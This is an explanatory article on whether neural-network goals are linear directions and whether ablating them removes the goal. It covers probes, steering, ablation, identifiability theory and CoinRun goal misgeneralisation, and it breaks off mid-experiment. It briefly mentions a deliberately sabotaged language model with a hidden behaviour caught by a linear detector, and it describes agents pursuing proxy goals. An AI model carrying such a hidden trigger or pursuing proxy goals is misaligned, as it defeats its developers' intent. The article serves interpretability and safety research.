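# Are a neural network's goals linear directions, and does removing the direction remove the goal?

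## What would it mean to find a goal inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs score well on some measure. The developers choose the measure, but nobody writes down what the finished network will pursue in a situation unlike its training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this out by examining the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. Much of this work assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

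If concepts are directions in a neural network, a goal might be one too. An engineer could then remove an unwanted goal from a trained network by subtracting a single vector, without retraining. Whether that can work depends on what "finding a goal" means, and researchers have meant several different things by it.

### Activations and directions

Networks compute in stages called layers, each of which takes numbers from earlier layers and produces new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The activations at one layer form a list, or vector, written h. One can picture h as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often thousands in total.

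The layout of the list depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, often used for images and for agents that play video games from the screen, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that show how strongly one pattern appears at each place. A layer usually has many channels, so h can mean all the grids joined into one list, or the values of every channel at a single place.

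A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream at layer ℓ as a sum, which in simplified form is:

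h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. a_k is the output of the attention heads in layer k, which bring in information from other tokens, and m_k is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Because the stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it, and removing a component at one layer does not stop a later layer from adding it again.

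A direction is a vector u of length 1 in activation space. The amount of it present in h is the dot product h·u, which you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Most experiments on goals and directions combine three operations.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property from activations:

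ŷ = g(w·h + b)

The vector w and the constant b come from training, and g turns the score into a prediction. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction. The difference-of-means vector also gives a direction and takes less computation. It is the mean activation on inputs with the property minus the mean on inputs without it.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activations while the network runs, with α setting the strength:

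h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes a direction's component from the activations while the network runs, so that h′·u = 0:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Suppose a layer has two activations, which form a vector h. On a game screen that shows a coin, h = (4, 2), and on a screen without a coin, h = (1, 1). A trained probe with direction u = (0.6, 0.8) reports a coin whenever h·u exceeds 3. For the first screen, h·u = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, so the probe reports a coin. For the second, h·u = 1.4, so it reports none. Steering the second screen's h along u with α = 2 gives (1, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.6). This raises h·u to 3.4, so the probe wrongly reports a coin. Ablating u from the first screen's h gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which reduces h·u to 0.

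### When training fits two goals equally well

Safety researchers most want to find unintended goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game that generates a new layout for every level. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

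This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network in new situations competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training data as well as the intended one. The unintended goal is called the proxy goal, and here it is something like "move right". (The same paper describes a maze agent that heads for a corner and passes up the cheese.) A distinguishing input is one on which the two goals call for different actions, such as a level with the coin halfway along. The CoinRun training levels contained none, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other, and which goal the network learned depended on which was easier to learn. Moving the coin in some training levels adds distinguishing inputs.

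An agent that has lost its competence fails differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle, repeatedly incurring penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, because their definition requires that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out that capability.

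Langosco and colleagues make the distinction statistically, by asking whether an observed path is more probable as the work of an agent maximising some reward or as the output of a fixed rule from observations to moves. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random from unfamiliar starting points. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge by watching the agent and testing its capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) runs capability tests first, because an agent that keeps failing may find the task too hard.

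"Move right" was itself at first a guess, because "go to the wall" explains the same runs. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built a level whose end wall the agent could pass through, and it went straight through all 114 times it got there. Their network has two outputs. The actor picks the moves, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies. They share the same convolutional layers, so those layers must contain information about the wall. Anyone who found that information and called it the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

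### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "the goal is this direction" can contain three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the goal can be read from the activations, that the network uses this information, and that nothing else carries it.

Researchers test whether a property can be read from a network by training a probe and checking it on examples that weren't used in training. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible enough probe will fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the experimenter may have tested for the wrong property. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe such a case in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or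 a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the property and dataset.

Showing that a network uses a direction requires intervening on it. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, and steering tests whether adding more of it shifts the behaviour. Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those computed on another, which tests whether the replacement activations are enough to produce the behaviour. Probes can find information that the network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the vectors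 at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that edited activations often fall outside the range the network produces naturally. These activations can trigger a hidden pathway (a chain of network components that carries information to the output) and produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. A crude edit may also stop the unwanted behaviour by breaking the network. If an edited CoinRun agent stands still, it no longer runs past the coin, but that doesn't show that the edit removed its goal.

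Deletion requires that nothing else carry the information, which seems to be the hardest of the three claims to establish. In the two-number example, ablating u changes the activation for the screen with a coin to (1.6, −1.2) and the activation for the screen without one to (0.16, −0.12). The old probe scores both at 0, but a new probe that uses only the first number can separate them. Ablating the direction of the difference between the two original activations, (3, 1) scaled to length 1, would instead have moved both to (−0.2, 0.6), where no probe could separate them. One test of deletion is therefore to train a new probe on the edited activations. Researchers call a property erased when no probe of a stated kind can recover it. This applies only to the activations that were edited, and the same information may reach the output by another pathway. For this reason, as Barez and colleagues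 point out, unchanged behaviour after a removal does not show that the network made no use of what was removed.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report a case where the three claims get different answers. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, and found 122 attention heads whose summed output encodes the next sub-task.

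- **Reading.** Three tokens before the code for a sub-task begins, a description decoded from this vector matched the coming operation at least 90 percent of the time, with another language model as judge.
- **Use.** Inserted at a similar point into a program in a different programming language, the vector triggered the same operation about 87 percent of the time.
- **Exclusiveness.** When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model carried out the next sub-task nearly as well as before. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250.

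Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the resilience to redundant pathways through the remaining heads. An experimenter who had only removed the 122 heads might have concluded that those heads did nothing.

The evidence needed depends on the purpose. For an alarm, it is enough to show that the goal can be read from the network. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a linear detector that almost perfectly identified when a deliberately sabotaged language model switched to its hidden behaviour, though it did not show how the model switched. Steering also requires evidence that the network uses what is read. Anyone who expects a deletion to end the pursuit of a goal needs all three kinds of evidence.

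### The coin and the seeking of the coin

The word "goal" can also mean either a target or an objective. A network represents the coin as a target if it has information about where the coin is, and as an objective if it has information that makes the coin the thing to reach. A network could well have the target without the objective. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin may still compute the coin's position.

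Some designs represent the state of the world and its desirability in separate modules. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe PlaNet, an agent that plans with three learned models. One estimates the current state, one predicts how actions will change it, and a reward model scores the predicted results. In such an agent, the state estimate would include the coin's position, and the reward model would determine how desirable the coin is. Better prediction would make the agent more competent, but if the reward model were biased, the agent would become more competent at pursuing the wrong outcomes. The CoinRun agent doesn't have separate modules, since one network turns the screen into a move. Ngo and colleagues say that a network plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether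 it will lead to favoured outcomes. They say the extent to which networks like the CoinRun agent do this is an open question.

Objectives are also hard to find with these methods. Probes and differences of means both need examples that differ in the property being sought. The coin's position changes from level to level, but an agent that always moves right has the same objective in every level, so there is nothing to contrast. The tendency may be stored in the weights, with no activation that represents it. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation allows for this, because it concerns behaviour and does not require an internal representation of a goal.

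*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the doubt further. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers failed. The researchers argue that the same goal can take so many forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment is weaker evidence about directions than it may appear, because it compared raw weights across networks, whereas a probe compares activations within one network. It is still a reason not to assume that there must be a goal to find.

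A goal representation is information in the activations that the network uses to determine which outcome its actions pursue. The coin's position qualifies only if the agent uses it to decide where to go. Experiments can help distinguish a target from an objective. An edit that sends the agent to a spot with no coin has probably changed a target. An edit that changes whether the agent goes for the coin, while leaving the coin's position readable and the agent's skill intact, is more likely to have changed an objective. The sub-task vector of Sen Sharma and colleagues is closer to a target, since it specifies the next operation and they assume that the model tends to do what the prompt lists. Deleting a target may leave the objective unchanged, with the agent searching for the target or falling back on some other habit.

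## When does theory guarantee that a concept is a direction?

The idea that concepts are directions comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" runs roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Theorists have since proved a partial guarantee that trained networks have this structure in the last layer, for models with many possible outputs, such as language models. They have proved much less about the middle layers, where researchers usually make their edits, and about agents that choose between a few actions.

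### Three versions of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims that are all called the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that changing a concept always moves a vector along the same line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

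To connect these claims, they start from the way a language model produces its output. The model computes a vector f(x) from the text x so far, and it stores a vector g(y) for every token y that could come next. The probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Researchers call this function the softmax. The vector f(x) is the model's last representation, the final set of activations before the output.

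Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can vary independently, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. If g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all similar differences point the same way, their shared direction is a reading vector, r. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "king") are a positive multiple of f(x)·r, so r works as a linear probe. It can isolate gender better than a trained probe, which might partly detect French if the French texts it was trained on were mostly about men.

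A writing vector, w, comes from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding w to f(x) makes the feminine word more likely without changing the odds for any causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary freely alongside gender. Language is causally separable from gender, since English and French both have words for king and queen.

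Park and colleagues found such directions for various concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. However, the proofs assume that the differences are parallel, so they show how the three claims are related if a concept has a direction, but not whether it has one.

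### Two models with the same outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, ask what two models must have in common internally if they behave identically. Suppose that one model has vectors f and g, a second has f′ and g′, and both give every output the same probability on every input. Choose any output y₀ as a reference. Dividing the probability of y by the probability of y₀ cancels the sum in the softmax, and taking the logarithm leaves

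log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must also match:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Let M be the number of entries in f(x). Writing this equation for M different outputs gives M equations. Put the M differences from the first model side by side as the columns of a square matrix L, and those from the second model into L′. The equations become

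Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. If both matrices have inverses, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

L and L′ contain only output vectors, so A is the same for every input. The two networks may have different weights, but one fixed linear map turns the last representation of one into that of the other. This property is called linear identifiability.

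The inverses exist only under Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition. A model needs at least M + 1 outputs, and M of the differences between them must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Language models usually have enough outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and representations with on the order of thousands of entries. Roeder and colleagues argue that, with enough outputs, random initial weights almost always produce M linearly independent differences.

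### All models or none

Linear identifiability does not imply that any particular concept is a direction. What it implies, as Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) put it in the title of *All or None*, is that certain linear properties hold either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Probes show why. If a probe with weights v works on the first model, then

v·f(x) = v·(A f′(x)) = (Aᵀv)·f′(x)

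so a probe with weights Aᵀv makes identical predictions on the second. If no linear probe works on one model, none works on the other. Whether the last representation is linear in this sense therefore depends on the model's behaviour and not on the accidents of one training run.

Marconato and colleagues also drop the diversity condition and the requirement that both models' representations have the same width. Only part of f(x) can affect the output. For example, if all the differences g(y) − g(y₀) lie in a plane, anything in f(x) at right angles to that plane has no effect on the probabilities. If two models have the same outputs, the parts of their representations that can affect the output are linearly related. The rest can differ in any way, including non-linearly. The all-or-none result therefore covers only linear properties that lie within the part that can affect the output.

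One of their lemmas gives the exact condition for two pairs of words to share a direction. Within the part of the space that affects the output probabilities, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" if and only if the log-odds for one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds for the other in every context. In principle, you could check this from the output probabilities alone.

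Plots of real models' full representations often show parallel differences, even though the theorem allows arbitrary distortion outside the part that affects the output. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training method makes such regular representations more likely.

There is also a theory of why linear properties would arise at all. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts c, each with a limited number of values, generate the text. They show that a model trained to predict the next token would then have

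f(x) ≈ A [log p(c|x)] + b

where the bracket is a list of log-probabilities, one for every combination of concept values. Besides diversity, the approximation requires that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that certain tokens hardly change the probabilities of the concepts. The last condition is awkward, because A is itself built from those changes. The list can also be far longer than f(x). Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so a representation with a few thousand entries may not preserve all of them separately.

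### The same concept at a different angle

A linear map preserves what a probe can read, but it can change angles and lengths. Ablation depends on both. Suppose that two models have last representations with only two entries and choose between four words, the English and French words for king and queen. Whenever the first model computes f = (a, b), the second computes (a + b, b). Their output vectors differ too, in a way that keeps every score f·g the same. On one input, the first model computes (2, 1) and the second computes (3, 1):

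| Word | g in the first model | g in the second model | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |

Before ablation, the two models behave identically, assigning log-odds of 2 to the feminine word and 1 to the French word. In the first model, the reading vector for gender is (1, 0). Ablating it changes f to (0, 1), which reduces the feminine log-odds to 0 and leaves the French log-odds at 1. In the second model, the reading vector is (1, −1), and ablating it changes f from (3, 1) to (2, 2). This also reduces the feminine log-odds to 0, but it raises the French log-odds from 1 to 2, making the model more likely to answer in French.

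Ablating the second model's writing vector, (1, 0), works no better, because it changes f to (0, 1), which makes the masculine word more likely. Removing only gender requires both vectors. You measure gender with the reading vector, which gives 2, and subtract 2 times the writing vector, which leaves (1, 1). The feminine log-odds are then 0, and the French log-odds are still 1.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a map A turns one model's activations into another's, it also turns the first model's writing vectors and difference-of-means vectors into the second's, while reading vectors change by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. Yao and colleagues prove that no single conversion between reading and writing vectors is right for every A. Converting between them requires choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, such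 as the ordinary dot product. Ablation depends on that choice because it uses one vector both to measure and to subtract.

Yao and colleagues accept that a single network's activations have definite values and that subtracting a component from them is well defined. But they argue that if a geometric finding would differ between equivalent models, it describes only one set of weights, so researchers should check that it is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general.

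Park and colleagues respond to the problem by choosing an inner product that fits the concepts. Under their causal inner product, the reading vectors of causally separable concepts are at right angles. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product also converts each reading vector into the matching writing vector. To estimate it, they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you nothing about its value on a causally separable one. They arrive at

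⟨r, s⟩ = rᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ s

where r and s are reading vectors and Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together. The formula works on the four words above. In the second model, Cov(g)⁻¹ has rows (8, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the reading vector (1, −1) gives (4, 0), which points along the writing vector.

That example has a perfectly balanced vocabulary, and real vocabularies are less balanced. The requirement of right angles also leaves one free parameter per dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these parameters, so they use the most convenient values. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly at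 right angles, and rescaling by the covariance can strengthen this effect. Finding right angles is therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. A better test is whether the resulting writing vector changes one concept without changing the others.

### Middle layers and nearly equal outputs

These theorems apply to the activations just before the output. At a middle layer, two networks with identical outputs could have non-linearly related activations, as long as their later layers compensated for the difference. Inside an attention head, the geometry can be arbitrary even for one network. A head takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map of the queries can be offset by a matching map of the keys, which leaves the output unchanged. The angle between two keys can therefore change without affecting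 the network's behaviour. These maps do not change the residual stream.

The theorems also assume exactly equal outputs, which separately trained networks never have. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related as they increased the data, network size and amount of training. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that representations are close to linearly related. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

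In their construction, inputs form clusters, each pointing roughly towards the output vector of its correct label. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the space. Both models give almost all the probability to the same label, so the order affects only how they divide the small remainder. Making the output vectors longer shrinks both the remainder and the divergence towards zero. It does not change the representations, and there is still no linear map between them. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well.

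They then define a stricter distance, which compares the log-odds of all outputs, including the unlikely ones. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε. The bound gets looser as M grows, but in experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations. Large models may therefore be close to linearly related in practice, although good performance alone does not prove it.

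### Agents with few actions

An agent that picks its moves with a softmax fits the same formula, with actions in place of tokens. If it has k actions, there are only k − 1 differences from the reference action, so the diversity condition fails whenever the last representation has k or more entries. If an agent like the one in CoinRun has 15 actions and 256 activations in its last layer, the differences span at most 14 dimensions, and equal action probabilities leave at least 242 dimensions unconstrained. If a critic estimates reward linearly from the same layer, requiring equal reward estimates too constrains at most one more dimension.

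The more general theorem of Marconato and colleagues still applies within those 14 dimensions, but they contain the agent's relative preference for each action on the current screen. An agent that runs right to reach a coin and one that runs right to reach a wall could have the same preferences throughout training. The information that distinguishes them might be in the other 242 dimensions or in an earlier layer. The theorem does not guarantee that information there is linear, or that a second agent with the same behaviour has it at all. A steering vector's effect on the agent's actions also doesn't determine the vector uniquely, since two vectors that differ only in those 242 dimensions have the same effect.

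Agents may well represent their goals linearly even where theory doesn't guarantee it, but we need experiments on the agents themselves to find out.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts in language models can't be represented by a single direction. Yao and colleagues cite Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. The models compute with the whole circle, so the representation needs at least two dimensions.

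Removing the day of the week completely means removing the whole plane that the days lie in. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right. Ablating the horizontal direction leaves only each day's height. The heights are all different (0 for Monday, 0.78 for Tuesday and 0.97 for Wednesday, for example), so a new probe could still tell the days apart.

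Researchers disagree on whether to call such features non-linear. Marconato and colleagues call them non-linear and leave open whether all models with the same outputs share them. Yao and colleagues count a plane as a two-dimensional linear feature, because an invertible linear map always turns one plane into another. If a circle appeared in the last representation of a model that met the diversity condition, an equally wide model with the same outputs would have a circle or an ellipse in its place. Lee and colleagues also list more recent research on representation manifolds, a general term for such curved shapes.

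### How a concept comes to share one direction

A concept can also have slightly different directions in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how well the directions agree and work out how the agreement changes during training. Their simplest case uses squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting the mean activation for red circles from the mean for red squares gives one direction for shape, u_red. Doing the same with the blue shapes gives u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

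α = (u_red·u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours, as the hypothesis requires, and a score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

The score predicts whether a probe transfers from one context to the other. Take a probe whose direction is u_red scaled to length 1, and apply it to blue shapes. The gap between its average scores for blue squares and blue circles is the dot product of the probe's direction and u_blue, which equals ‖u_blue‖α. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, each is a distance of ‖u_blue‖α/2 from it. If individual scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around their average, the error rate is

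error ≈ Φ(−‖u_blue‖α / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If ‖u_blue‖ is six times σ, the error is about 0.1 percent at α = 1, 7 percent at α = 0.5 and 50 percent at α = 0. A negative α makes the probe worse than guessing. The formula assumes a threshold suited to the blue shapes, and one carried over from the red shapes could do worse. In CoinRun, for example, a coin probe trained only on levels with the coin at the wall could fail on distinguishing inputs.

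Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly for a simple two-layer network without non-linear steps. The score it ends up with depends only on the data:

α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν_x is the strength of the part of the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network is trained to produce. The final score is 1 if either ratio is 0, and 0.6 if both are 0.25. If a network starts with very small weights, its score can stay close to 1 for a long time before falling towards the final value, so a probe's success may depend on when training stopped.

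In practice, the abstraction score levelled off well below 1 in a deep convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes. The non-linear functions that networks apply between layers may be part of the reason. For very wide two-layer networks, Yang and colleagues prove that two common types of these functions never bring the score closer to 1 and generally lower it. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B by switching off the non-linear function in the multilayer perceptron just before the activations they measured. The score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the change from English to Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, although the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

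## Can data or behaviour show which direction is the goal?

Even if a network represents its goal as a direction, researchers have to estimate that direction from examples and then check it against the network's behaviour. Either step can leave them with the wrong direction. If the intended goal and a proxy goal coincide in every example, the examples may fit several directions equally well. Several directions may also change the network's behaviour in the same way, so a direction can pass a steering test without being the one the network uses.

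### When the goal and the proxy coincide

Suppose that a version of CoinRun has some levels that run from right to left, and that one layer of the agent's network has only two activations, h = (c, r). c is +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and r encodes the direction of the wall at the end of the level in the same way. Reaching the coin is the intended goal, and reaching the wall is the proxy. In training the coin is always next to the wall, so h is always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

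A researcher who wants a direction for the coin might take the difference of means, (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which points along (1, 1). A max-margin probe, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, gives the same direction. Both methods weight c and r equally, but a probe that used only c or only r would be just as accurate on these levels, so the data give no reason to prefer any of the three directions.

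Now suppose that the policy, the part of the network that turns activations into moves, reads only r. The agent runs right if r is positive and left if r is negative, so it has learned the proxy. Ablating (1, 1) subtracts the average of c and r from both activations, which has the following effects:

| Level | h before | h after | What the agent does after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, coin and wall on the right | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Has no signal to follow |
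| Training, coin and wall on the left | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | Has no signal to follow |
| Coin on the right, wall on the left | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | Runs left to the wall, as before |
| Coin on the left, wall on the right | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Runs right to the wall, as before |

Removing the (1, 1) direction stops the agent from seeking the wall only on levels where seeking it was harmless. On the distinguishing inputs, the projection of h onto (1, 1) is zero, so the edit changes nothing and the agent still passes up the coin. Tests on the training levels would miss this failure, because there the probe was perfectly accurate, ablation stopped the behaviour, and a new probe would find nothing in the edited activations.

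The projection is zero because the two signals have the same size. If the coin signal has size a and the wall signal has size b, both methods give the direction (a, b). Ablating this direction on a distinguishing input multiplies the wall signal by 2a² / (a² + b²). If the wall signal is three times the size of the coin signal, this factor is 0.2, and the edit removes most of the proxy. If the coin signal is twice the size of the wall signal, the factor is 1.6, and the edit strengthens the wall's pull. The researcher can't tell from training levels alone which will happen, because the two signals always appear together in those levels as one combined vector.

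A researcher can separate the two directions by fitting them on data that include distinguishing inputs. If all four combinations of coin and wall are equally common, the difference of means is (2, 0) when the data are labelled by the coin's position and (0, 2) when they are labelled by the wall's. The researcher can then ablate each direction in turn. Removing (1, 0) doesn't change the agent's moves, but removing (0, 1) leaves it with no signal on any level, which shows that it was following the wall.

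A few distinguishing inputs may not be enough. If they make up 10 percent of the levels, the difference of means for the wall points along (0.8, 1). Ablating that direction on the input (1, −1) only weakens the wall signal from −1 to about −0.88. The researcher can correct this by weighting the examples so that all four combinations count equally. A max-margin probe would do better in this idealised case. Because r alone predicts the label perfectly, even a few distinguishing inputs would give (0, 1). With noisy activations, the probe would need more distinguishing inputs.

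*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, makes the same point about methods that learn concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method will recover something that does not correspond to either one separately. Inputs chosen to tell goals apart can also separate only the goals that someone thought of, which is why Langosco and colleagues had to build a special level to distinguish "go to the wall" from "move right".

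### Red things or crosses?

Trained agents do settle ambiguities like this in ways that the reward did not determine. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze. Each agent's object had a fixed colour and shape. If it was a red cross, for example, the reward was compatible with seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from four colours and six shapes, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

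Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour. Of all the features, the cross shape attracted the agents most and black attracted them least. The choices were also fairly consistent, so the agents were mostly not wandering at random when they met unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

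Most of the agents had a second stage of training with a new goal object. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for colours and shapes that the second object did not have. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up preferring. Data from the last stage alone may therefore not show everything an agent pursues.

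Brown and Young measured choices rather than activations, but their results show what data a search for a goal direction would need. The difference between an agent's mean activations with and without a red cross would combine colour and shape. Separating them requires objects such as red rings and blue crosses, and a record of which ones the agent chooses.

### Different vectors that steer alike

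A researcher might vary the data well and find a vector that steers the model as intended. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this success does not single out that vector, because infinitely many others would have the same effect.

Their proof starts from the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to every possible next token. Let o(h) be the list of logits that results from activations h at some middle layer. For a small enough change to h, the effect on the logits is approximately linear:

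o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each activation. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes with one activation. The null space of J consists of all vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, meaning that adding them has no effect on the logits. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ steers exactly as v does, at every strength for which the approximation holds. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so a single non-zero v₀ is enough to give infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

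The algebra is sound, but it applies only if the null space contains more than the zero vector. This must be true for a game-playing agent like the one in CoinRun, which has far fewer actions than activations. A language model has far more tokens than activations in a layer, so the shape of the matrix does not guarantee a direction that has no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that most directions in a language model probably have very little effect. This result is weaker, because a long enough vector in such a direction can still change the output. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so two steering vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt.

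Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by steering at the middle layer. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the difference of means as the steering vector v. They added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and used text classifiers to compare the outputs from the two vectors.

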